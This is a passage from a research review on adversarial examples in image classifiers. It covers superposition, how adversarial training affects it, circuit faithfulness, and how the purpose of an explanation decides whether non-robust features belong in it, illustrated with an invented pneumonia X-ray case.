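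Stevinson's team tested this by varying how features occurred together in the training data, then checking whether attacks made for one network also worked on another trained from different random starting weights. When the features were independent, the networks arranged them differently and 5 per cent of attacks carried over. When the features came in linked pairs, 33 per cent did. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours tended to occur together, nearly all the networks arranged the features the same way and 98 per cent of attacks carried over. The researchers attribute this to networks learning to prevent interference between features that often occur together, which leaves fewer possible arrangements when correlations are strong.

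An attack can therefore transfer even if it contains nothing that predicts the class. This complicates the test by Crawford and colleagues, because interference that appears in all their retrained copies would count as a change to a predictive feature.

It is harder to explain through interference how new networks learned to classify real images from relabelled attacks. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the attacks contain interfering combinations of useful circuits. But if the features that interfere with "frog" have nothing to do with frogs, a new network could learn to associate them with the label "frog" without getting better at recognising real frogs. The explanation works only if the features that overlap with a class also tend to occur with it, which would make some of them predictive.

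A little evidence supports such a link. In the image classifiers that Stevinson's team trained, classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, tended to have similar directions. Interference and non-robust features may therefore overlap in real networks.

### Interference in vision transformers

The same researchers trained vision transformers on four sets of photographs and inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores. They then tested whether the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would change the scores of other classes. For instance, an attack that changed the classification from truck to car also lowered the horse score and raised the ship score. For each attack, the team correlated the actual score changes with the predicted ones across every class except the original and the target.

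| Width of the narrow layer, as a share of the number of classes | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 correlation | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 58.7% | 0.89 | 66.3% | 0.61 |
| 0.3 | 79.0% | 0.81 | 66.2% | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 87.4% | 0.59 | 67.9% | 0.42 |
| 1.0 | 89.3% | 0.16 | 70.2% | 0.34 |

The high correlations are partly a mathematical result of using so few neurons. With a layer two neurons wide, all ten CIFAR-10 scores depend on two numbers, so an attack can hardly raise the car score without changing the others in a fixed pattern. When the layer had as many neurons as there were classes, the correlation was only 0.16, so the overlaps accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in the side effects.

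The team also trained transformers without a narrow layer and increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights. As the number of directions needed to capture 95 per cent of the variance in the activations fell from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Ordinary training choices can evidently have much the same effect as a narrow layer.

These results concern the form that attacks take and don't show that the networks with more interference were easier to attack. They also cover only the overlaps between classes at the end of the network, whereas most of the features in dispute are in earlier layers. Stevinson and his co-authors acknowledge that studying those layers requires a way to find the features first.

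### What robust training does to superposition

Gorton and Lewis found that adversarial training reduced interference in their small networks, as one might expect if interference causes vulnerability. At the same sparsity, adversarially trained networks stored fewer features per dimension than standard ones. In a closer comparison of two networks, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the standard network as in the robust one. But robust networks were often harder to attack than one would predict from their level of superposition.

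The true features of a trained image classifier are unknown, so researchers estimate them, usually with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of candidate features, using only a few at a time. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet18 classifiers that had been trained on ImageNet against attacks of different strengths. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of more robust classifiers more accurately. Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other explanation. Another possible explanation is that robust classifiers respond less to fine texture, which might make their activations simpler and easier to rebuild even if their features overlapped just as much.

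They also counted how many features were active for each image. In the last stage of ResNet18, the average rose from 126 on ordinary images to 351 after projected gradient descent, as one would expect if the attack disturbs many features at once. But after the one-step fast gradient sign method, the average was only 128. The autoencoders may also describe unusual activations poorly and so use more features than the network does.

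Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition. They too used sparse autoencoders, but counted features according to how much each one contributes. If pᵢ is the share of the total activation that belongs to feature i, the effective number of features is

F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Four features with equal shares of the activation count as 4, but if one has 97 per cent and the other three have 1 per cent each, they count as 1.2. The measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons. In 100 small networks, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values that the team computed directly from the weights.

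The team applied the measure to several kinds of network, trained on handwritten digits, pictures of clothes and CIFAR-10. Whether adversarial training raised or lowered the effective number of features depended on the difficulty of the task and the size of the network. The number rose to as much as twice its original value with two classes, but fell by up to 60 per cent with ten. Small networks tended to lose features and large ones to gain them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half their features while the deep layers gained up to four times as many. When the researchers cut the network to a quarter of its width, the gain in the deep layers disappeared.

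This rules out the claim that networks become robust only by reducing superposition. Its conflict with Gorton and Lewis's ResNet18 result is less direct than it may seem. Their networks had to distinguish 1,000 classes rather than ten, and in the experiments of Bereska's team harder tasks favoured a loss of features. The two measures also differ, and neither captures the overlaps between features. A network could gain features and still become harder to attack if it arranged them so that their side effects cancelled. Bereska and colleagues say that their measure is suitable for comparing networks but not for literally counting features, and that the causal link is still an open question.

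*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, August 2026) proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition by making a network discard its non-robust features, which leaves it with fewer features to store.

Elimadi tested this in networks with 100 features and 20 neurons, like those of Gorton and Lewis. He made 30 features "robust" by multiplying their values by 6, and he multiplied the values of the other 70 by 0.2. The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly those 70 features at all four levels of sparsity that he tested. At the two highest levels, the networks with standard training dropped none.

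The result is tidy partly because of how Elimadi built the data. The attacker could change each input by a tenth of the average input length. At the highest sparsity this is about 0.95, nearly five times the largest possible value of a weak feature. Training also put little pressure on the networks to keep weak features, because leaving one out adds only about 1/900 as much squared error as leaving out a strong one. The networks only reconstructed their inputs and did not predict labels, so "non-robust" here just means faint. Elimadi acknowledges that this only approximates the definition by Ilyas and colleagues. He also tested only levels of sparsity at which adversarial training consistently made networks drop more features.

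Even if the account is right, it only partly reconciles the two explanations. On this account, adversarial training makes the network robust by causing it to give up features that an attacker can easily change, and superposition falls as a by-product. The fall then gives no independent support to the claim that superposition causes vulnerability. But separate experiments by Stevinson's team still support that claim, because the features in them were equally strong and attacks succeeded only when the features overlapped. Both causes could operate in the same network, and dropping the brittle features would also reduce interference among the rest.

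Elimadi's account also cannot fully explain how adversarial training works in larger networks. Adversarial training increased the number of features in the wide networks that Bereska's team studied, which would not have happened if it worked only by discarding features.

### Objections to the link with superposition

Critics of the 2022 result pointed out that it was only a correlation. A network that learns more features might be easier to attack because the attacker has more features to work with, whether or not they overlap. But in the 400-neuron example, extra features don't help the attacker unless they overlap with the target. With 1,001 neurons, all 1,001 features could be at right angles, and the same 1,000 nudges would leave the target's reading unchanged. The test by Stevinson and colleagues with m equal to k also answers the objection well, because the evidence and the classes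 can stay the same while the layer becomes wide enough to separate them.

Another objection is that, in many networks, the estimate of features per dimension depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Elhage's team calculated it by adding up the squares of the weights and dividing by the number of neurons. If a network uses ReLU units without bias terms, doubling the weights in a layer quadruples the estimate but doesn't change how the network ranks the classes.

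The reply is that the 2022 networks could not change scale so freely. They used the same weights to compress the features and to reconstruct them, so doubling the weights would multiply a reading of 1 by 4 and spoil the reconstruction. Elhage's team also had a measure for individual features that does not depend on scale, and it broadly agreed with the simpler one. Shi and colleagues give a formula of this kind, called feature capacity:

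‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where wᵢ is the direction of feature i and the sum is over all features, including i itself. Doubling every weight multiplies the top and bottom by 16, so the ratio stays the same. The target in the 1,000-feature example has a capacity of 1/3.5, or about 0.29 of a dimension. The objection is therefore weak against the 2022 networks, but it is a good reason not to apply the simpler measure to ordinary classifiers.

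The objection that is hardest to answer comes from a study of larger networks. In 2022, Huang and colleagues found that deep, narrow networks were more robust than shallow, wide ones with the same performance and number of weights. One might expect narrow layers to cause more interference and make a network less robust, because they have fewer neurons to store their features.

Defenders replied that narrow layers don't necessarily mean more superposition. If two networks learn the same features and have the same total number of neurons, the deeper one can spread the features over more layers. The critics answered that if each layer has to carry the same amount of information about the image, a narrow layer must pack it more tightly. Both replies depend on how much superposition the networks contain, which Huang's comparison doesn't establish. Depth also changes many other properties of a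 network. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that crowding within layers is the main influence on a network's robustness.

### What a faithful circuit can leave out

Mechanistic interpretability does not entirely avoid this problem. It describes the circuit that computes the network's answer instead of searching for an image, but researchers have to decide which connections to include in the circuit, and they usually keep the ones that matter on natural images.

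Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, look for circuits in vision transformers. The components of such a network add their outputs to a shared running total, and a circuit is a subset of the connections between components. To find the circuit for one class, the researchers do the following:

1. Take 128 images of the class that the network classifies correctly.
2. Pair each image with a copy in which a program has removed the object and filled in the background.
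3. For each connection, replace the signal from the original image with the signal from the copy.
4. Discard the connection if the score of the class, compared with other classes, hardly changes.

They call a circuit *faithful* if the network performs nearly as well when only the circuit's connections carry signals from the original image. In one ImageNet transformer, circuits with fewer than 10 per cent of the connections gave almost perfect accuracy. A class circuit is defined by a set of images as well as a set of connections, so a circuit that is faithful for those images may not be faithful for others.

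The 1,000-feature example shows how such a procedure could miss the connections that an attack uses. On a natural image, each overlapping feature with a strength of no more than 1 changes the target's reading by at most 0.05. A researcher who removed these connections one at a time would find that none mattered. Removing all of them would usually change the reading by only about 0.16, which the threshold blocks, so the smaller circuit would give the right answer on nearly every natural image. Under the attack, however, the full network's reading would rise by 1.0, while the circuit's would not change.

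Whether this happens in real transformers is uncertain. The components in these circuits are large, and a single connection carries many features, so an attack might act through the connections that the researchers kept.

The omission is more direct in methods that treat each feature separately. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders to find features in every layer, then keeps only the most important ones for a given image and sets the others to their median values. It measures faithfulness as

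(circuit's score − empty circuit's score) / (full network's score − empty circuit's score)

If the full network gives a class a score of 10, the empty circuit gives it 2 and the circuit gives it 9.5, the faithfulness is (9.5 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 94 per cent. The researchers tested 1,500 photographs from ImageNet's validation set and averaged over circuits of different sizes. Faithfulness was 94.1 per cent for a standard vision transformer, and 85.1 and 82.3 per cent for two transformers trained in other ways.

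These figures depend on a correction to the gradients that the method uses to estimate which features matter. The researchers regarded noise in the gradients as an obstacle and removed some of it by cutting and rescaling parts of the backward pass, which raised faithfulness for the standard transformer from 74.2 to 94.1 per cent. This is good evidence for the barrier view, since ignoring part of the gradient gave a more accurate account of how the network handles photographs. But the test included no adversarial images, and the correction may have removed the directions that an attacker would use. The autoencoders also leave up to 15 per cent of the variance in each layer unexplained, and an attack could work through that part too.

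Researchers could test this by running a circuit on adversarial images. If the circuit made the same mistakes as the full network, the attack would work through the connections or features the researchers had kept. If the circuit still gave the right answers, the attack would depend on something they had left out. Żukowska and her co-authors suggest, as future work, studying how circuits relate to robustness on unfamiliar images.

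They did look for circuits behind one visible kind of attack, in which someone writes a misleading word across a photograph. This time they built the circuits from images with the words added. Weakening the signals in those circuits cut the success rate of large-text attacks from 39.1 to 2.8 per cent, while accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 57.0 to 55.8 per cent. A circuit can therefore capture an attack if researchers include attacked images when building it. An imperceptible attack may be harder to capture, because if it works by adding up the effects of very many weak connections, there may be no small circuit to find.

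## How the purpose of an explanation decides the question

A circuit can reproduce a network's answers on ordinary photographs and still lack the connections that an attack would use. That circuit explains the network well enough for someone who wants to predict those answers, but not for someone who wants to defend the network. Saliency maps and feature visualisations raise the same problem, so whether an explanation should include adversarial patterns depends on what it is for.

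### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's *plausibility*, which is how convincing it is to people, from its *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reaches its answer. Researchers often confuse the two. The paper is about language models, but the distinction applies equally to images. Its example is a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge will give legal weight to reasons the program never used.

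An explanation can help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the model more when the highlighting looked sensible, and they would make better decisions, although the highlighted words had nothing to do with the model's answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not rely on people's opinions of an explanation. Asking people to predict the model's output from an explanation is closer to a real test, because their predictions can be checked against the actual output.

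Many tests of faithfulness assume that two models which always give the same answers must reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently is unfaithful. In the example with 10,000 faint pixels, a copy of the network that gives z no weight agrees with the original on every natural image, because z is always 0 there, but only the original has a bright dot in its gradient map. The gradient therefore fails the test if the inputs are natural images. If the inputs include images in which an attacker has changed z, the two networks no longer agree, and their maps ought to differ.

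The test has no definite result until someone specifies the set of inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly suggest replacing the yes-or-no question with degrees of faithfulness, which may differ between tasks and between regions of the input space.

### True to the model or true to the data

A related choice concerns features that tend to occur together. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) examines this choice for Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the input features and the winnings are the model's output. A feature's score is the average change in the expected output when its value becomes known, taken over every order in which the features could become known.

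The calculation requires an assumption about the features that are still unknown. The *interventional* version draws their values from the data without regard to the known features. The *observational* version draws values that are likely to accompany the known ones.

Suppose pixels A and B are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the model's output is the value of A. In an image where both pixels are 1, the interventional version gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0. The observational version gives A 0.55 and B 0.45, because B's value is good evidence about A's.

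Chen's team argue that neither version is wrong. When a bank refuses someone a loan, that person wants to know what would change the decision, so the explanation should be true to the model. The team trained a model on real loan data, ranked each applicant's features by their scores, and replaced up to ten of them with their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they used the interventional ranking.

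A biologist looking for genes that affect how well a drug works cares less about the particular model. The team took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a linear model that tends to use one feature from each correlated group and leave out the rest. The observational ranking found more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to genes that the model had left out.

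The team got a similar benefit by changing the model instead. When they used a linear model that spreads its weight over correlated genes, the interventional version found more of the true ones. The model took seconds to fit, whereas the observational calculation took six hours. Ilyas and his co-authors make a comparable choice when they put the prior into a network's training rather than into the explanation.

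An explanation that is true to the data can hide which features an image classifier uses. Suppose a network recognises cats by a faint texture that usually accompanies pointed ears. An observational explanation could give the ears much of the credit even if the network ignored them. This would be useful for studying cats but would mislead someone studying the network. The credit also depends on the collection of images. If the ears and the texture occurred independently in it, the ears would get no credit.

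### Explanations confined to plausible images

The interventional version also has a drawback, because it combines parts of different images. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, object that the resulting images lie off the data manifold, where the model may behave erratically, as in deletion tests. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of a classifier that tends to label any picture full of random black pixels "dog".

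Frye's team tested explanations in a case where they knew the right answer. Each data point had 20 readings, which normally agreed. In the outliers, the first five readings disagreed with the other 15. A detector found every outlier, so a correct explanation should give those five readings the highest scores. About a quarter of the off-manifold explanations were wrong when there was hardly any noise, and about two thirds were wrong at the highest noise level. Explanations that used only plausible data were wrong much less often.

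The team also showed that off-manifold explanations can conceal bias. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, then retrained it to suppress its apparent dependence on sex. The two networks agreed on 98.5 per cent of people. The retrained network's off-manifold score for sex was zero, but its on-manifold score was similar to the original's, because it could still infer sex from other features.

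*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves a more general result. For any classifier, it is possible to construct another that behaves identically on the whole data manifold but produces almost any explanation its designer chooses. This is possible because training determines a classifier's behaviour only along the manifold, while many explanation methods respond mainly to directions that leave it. The paper proposes keeping only the part of an explanation that points along the manifold.

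Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, turn this into a condition that every explanation should meet. They measure

length of the part along the manifold / length of the whole explanation

On a version of MNIST with 1,024 pixels and a known ten-dimensional manifold, the gradient's alignment with the manifold averaged 0.31 for a standard network and 0.68 for an adversarially trained one. A random map would score about 0.1. In a user study with photographs, participants were asked 300 times which of two methods' maps better highlighted the object. They chose the better-aligned method's map 217 times and the raw gradient 36 times. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, these choices are evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

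Bordt and his co-authors require an explanation to be related both to the model and to the structure of the data. They do not think alignment with the data manifold is enough, because a random pattern drawn along the manifold would look structured but have no connection with the network. They also exclude off-manifold patterns, even if the network responds strongly to them.

In the 10,000-pixel example, this condition works better than a smoothness prior. The part of the gradient that lies along the manifold has only about a hundredth of the gradient's length, and it consists of exactly the faint pixels. Keeping only that part removes z without hiding anything the network relies on, whereas the smoothness prior removed both z and the faint pixels.

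For real photographs, researchers have to estimate the manifold with another model, and Sarpong and Commey point out that this model needs checking too. Bordt's team trained their classifiers on images that an autoencoder had generated or reconstructed, so the classifiers could not learn any faint texture that the autoencoder had lost. They found that the off-manifold part of an explanation consisted of unrelated spots, but this result can't show what that part would contain for a classifier trained on the original photographs.

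### The case for reporting every sensitivity

Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, start from the principle that an explanation should show what a model does, not what its user expects. If the output changes sharply between nearly identical inputs, the explanation should too. They require that a small increase in a feature raise the output if the feature's score is positive and lower it if the score is negative. They prove that any method with guarantees as strong as the gradient's must be qualitatively equivalent to the gradient.

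The proofs by Potyka and his co-authors assume that inputs vary continuously, but pixel values are whole numbers, which they think partly explains the noisy gradients of image classifiers. Their theory therefore does not show that the raw gradient is the best explanation of such a classifier, though it does support the view that a noisy explanation may correctly describe an erratic network.

They also give an example in which staying close to the data conceals bias. Suppose a credit model has learned to give everyone in one ethnic group a low score, and most people in that group have low incomes. A simple explanation could reproduce nearly all the scores from income alone, making the model look unbiased. Testing only realistic cases makes the problem worse, because few of them separate income from ethnicity.

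This result and the census experiment seem to conflict because the bias is hidden differently in the two models. The census model infers sex from other features, which an on-manifold explanation can reveal. The credit model uses ethnicity directly, although income appears to account for the scores, and changing ethnicity alone can reveal this. An auditor who doesn't know which form of bias to expect needs both kinds of explanation.

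Attacks are another reason to look beyond plausible images. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) cites several earlier studies that found adversarial examples leave the manifold, so an explanation confined to it would miss them. However, *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports that attacks along an estimated manifold succeeded more often than attacks away from it, for both standard and adversarially trained networks. Nobody knows the true manifold, so it is unclear how many attacks leave it.

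Ordinary changes in conditions can have a similar effect. A hospital's new scanner produces a kind of image that was not in the training data, so an explanation that covers only the old images does not show how the network will respond to the new ones.

### Five purposes and an X-ray classifier

People want explanations of image classifiers for at least five purposes, and these differ in which patterns the explanation should include:

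| Purpose | Non-robust features | Adversarial bugs | Interference | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting answers on natural images | Include those the network relies on | Leave out | Include only if it changes answers on such images | Use the explanation to predict answers on new images from the same source |
| Finding spurious cues | Include, and look for their cause | Leave out | Include if an ordinary object can trigger it | Separate the cue from the class in new images and check for the predicted errors |
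| Predicting failure under attack | Include | Include | Include | Predict which new attacks will succeed |
| Learning about the world | Include as hypotheses | Leave out | Leave out | Look for the pattern with other models and instruments, then change its supposed cause |
| Giving a person usable reasons | Include, in words if a picture can't show them | Leave out unless someone may have tampered with the image | Include only if it affected this answer | Check that acting on the reason has the promised effect, and test faithfulness separately |

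An invented case shows how the answers can differ for a single network. A hospital trains a classifier to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The classifier measures a visible shadow, s, and a texture, t, so faint that an imperceptible change to the image can reverse it. Such a texture is realistic, since the biomedical study from April 2026 found useful non-robust features in pneumonia X-rays.

Let the label be +1 for pneumonia and −1 for healthy lungs. The shadow averages 1 times the label and the texture 1.5 times the label, each with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. The classifier's score is

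score = s + 1.5t

The classifier is right on 96.4 per cent of the hospital's images, but on only 84.1 per cent if someone removes the texture from them. Suppose it also has an adversarial bug: it responds strongly to a pattern that never appears in X-rays.

The texture has two possible causes. In the tissue version of the case, infected lung tissue produces it. In the scanner version, it comes from a scanner that the hospital uses for all its pneumonia patients and nobody else. The images, the labels and the network's weights are the same in both versions.

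The cause makes no difference to someone who wants to predict the network's answers at this hospital. If they knew only about the shadow, they would predict about 85 per cent of the answers correctly. If they also knew about the texture and how much weight it has, they could predict them all. An explanation for this purpose should therefore include the texture but not the bug.

An attacker also has no reason to care whether the texture came from tissue or from a scanner, because reversing it in every image lowers the accuracy to 24.4 per cent in either case. The attacker could use the bug instead of the texture, so an explanation that left out the bug would give the hospital false confidence.

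Someone looking for spurious cues needs to know what causes the texture. Suppose the classifier is sent to a second hospital, which assigns patients to the two kinds of scanner at random. In the tissue version, accuracy stays at 96.4 per cent if both kinds of scanner record the texture equally well. In the scanner version, accuracy stays at 96.4 per cent for patients whose scanner happens to match their diagnosis but drops to 24.4 per cent for the others. Overall accuracy is then 60.4 per cent, which is lower than if the classifier ignored the texture.

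The network and its original images are identical in both versions, so studying them can't distinguish the two. An explanation method can only draw attention to the texture. To tell the versions apart, the hospital would have to scan the same patients on both machines, or at least find out which machine took each image.

### Readable attacks as a way to find spurious cues

Ordinary adversarial perturbations are of little help in this search because people can't tell what they show. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, looked for attacks that people can describe. Their main method works as follows:

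1. Use an image generator to draw a patch that covers a sixteenth of a photograph.
2. Adjust the generator's internal activations until the patch makes a classifier choose a target class, whatever photograph it is on and wherever it lies.
3. Penalise high-frequency patterns along the way and, if the patch should be a disguised one, also penalise it for looking unrealistic or like the target class.
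4. Look at several finished patches for something that resembles a real object.
5. Paste ordinary pictures of that object into new photographs and see whether the classifier makes the predicted mistake.

In one case, Casper and colleagues wanted a ResNet50 to mistake bees for flies, and the patches showed coloured balls. They then pasted a picture of a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The classifier went from 55 per cent confidence that the photograph showed a bee to 97 per cent confidence that it showed a fly.

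The pasting step is necessary because a patch might work because of some hidden pattern rather than the coloured balls. No optimiser had altered the traffic light, so its success supports the team's interpretation. The evidence is still modest, and the team describes the test as a proof of concept. For most attacks, they tried up to ten natural pictures, and they displayed the six photographs out of 50 on which the picture worked best.

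The generator and the penalties are priors of the kind that Ilyas and his co-authors criticised, but they suit the purpose of Casper's team, which was to find some failures that people could understand and check, not to list everything the network responds to. The priors had mixed effects on the strength of the attacks. The least effective of the seven methods the team compared optimised pixels directly, without the generator or the disguise penalties. But among some of the other methods, better disguised patches fooled the classifier less strongly.

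This method would probably miss the texture in the X-rays, because the penalty suppresses fine patterns and a person has to recognise what the patch shows. Readable attacks can reveal a spurious cue, but failing to find one this way is weak evidence that none exists.

### Artefact or knowledge

For a scientist studying pneumonia, the texture would be a discovery if infected tissue caused it, but misleading if the scanner did. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) note in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that a scientist may tolerate false positives in an explanation more readily than omissions, because expert knowledge can weed out false positives, while omissions can hide a possible finding. This is a reason not to use priors that remove unreadable patterns when the aim is to learn about the world.

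A pattern does not count as knowledge just because it is predictive. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) argues that such patterns can also be *artefacts*, and that researchers have wrongly assumed they must be either signal or noise. An artefact can be useful for prediction but comes partly from the way a system processes its input. For example, a lens flare gives information about where the light sources in a scene are, but its shape and colour depend on the lens. Similarly, in the Gibbs phenomenon, a sum of waves that approximates a signal with a sudden jump overshoots next to the jump. The overshoot accurately shows where the jump is but gives the wrong height for the signal there.

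Buckner doesn't conclude that all patterns people can't read are artefacts. Birds with four kinds of colour receptor can see contrasts in plumage that people can't, and those contrasts may matter in choosing a mate. He also speculates that programs that predict how proteins fold may succeed by using patterns too complex for people to grasp. Whether a pattern is an artefact can also depend on the purpose, since a film director may add lens flares deliberately.

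He suggests three ways to investigate a doubtful pattern: trace it to the design choices that produce it, check whether very different methods also find it, and test whether changing it has the expected effect on the world. The X-ray case suggests that these are not equally reliable. The scanner's texture is in the images themselves, so many different networks trained on them could find it, and no choice of network design would explain it. Comparing networks can therefore reveal artefacts that come from the network, but it can't reveal artefacts that come from the instrument that took the images.

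Researchers could learn more by intervening, such as by scanning a patient on another machine, or treating the infection to see whether the texture fades. Buckner acknowledges that some sciences can't meet such a strict requirement and may have to accept a pattern that stays reliable across many situations.

He describes non-robust features as ones that people can't understand, which differs from the formal definition. His questions also apply to robust features, because robustness does not show where a pattern comes from.

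### Reasons that a person can use

Someone who has to act on a single answer needs a different kind of explanation than a scientist does. Subhash and her co-authors give the example of a loan applicant who wants to know what to change. The applicant's list of features should be short and contain no false positives, so that changing a listed feature affects the decision.

In the X-ray case, a doctor has to decide whether to trust the classifier. A map that highlighted only the shadow would look convincing, but it would leave out the texture, which supplies 69 per cent of the average score (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 out of 3.25). Such a map would be the kind of plausible but unfaithful explanation that Jacovi and Goldberg warn about. A picture of the texture would be faithful but would mean nothing to the doctor.

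Unlike either picture, a sentence can tell the doctor that most of the score comes from a texture that people cannot see, and what causes that texture. If infected tissue causes it, the texture may deserve as much trust as a laboratory test that has proved accurate. If the scanner causes it, the doctor should disregard that part of the score. The hospital could test the explanation by checking whether doctors who receive it overrule the classifier in the right cases. It should also remove the texture from some images and measure how much the score changes, because better decisions alone would not show that the explanation correctly describes what the classifier uses.

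### Whether faithfulness becomes a matter of taste

If an explanation's purpose decides what it should contain, a researcher with attractive pictures might always find a purpose for them. Whether an explanation is faithful would then seem to depend on what its audience wanted.

Choosing a purpose settles which inputs and which changes the explanation has to cover, but how well it covers them is a matter of fact. Someone who predicts the X-ray classifier's answers by assuming that it looks only at the shadow will be wrong about 15 per cent of the time at the original hospital, however convincing doctors find that explanation, and far more often if an attacker has reversed the texture.

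The objection is stronger against researchers who choose the purpose after seeing the results. They could make a picture to reveal what a network detects, find that the picture predicts the network's behavior poorly, and then present it as a way to suggest hypotheses. Stating the purpose and the test beforehand prevents this.

Some choices remain even then. Potyka and his co-authors concede that there are several ways to quantify a feature's effect on the output, and Shapley values can divide the same credit as 1 and 0 or as 0.55 and 0.45. Researchers can test the consequences of these choices, as Chen's team did with loans and genes. The purpose can also be too narrow. A hospital that asks only about ordinary X-rays may have a faithful answer and still be unprepared for an attack, because it misjudged what it needed to know.

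Agreeing on a purpose would not end the dispute between the barrier view and the hiding view. Both views concern natural images, for which an explanation should leave out adversarial bugs and include any non-robust features the network relies on. Supporters of both could accept that rule and still disagree about how much of the noise in a particular picture comes from bugs and how much from non-robust features, which only experiments on the network can settle.
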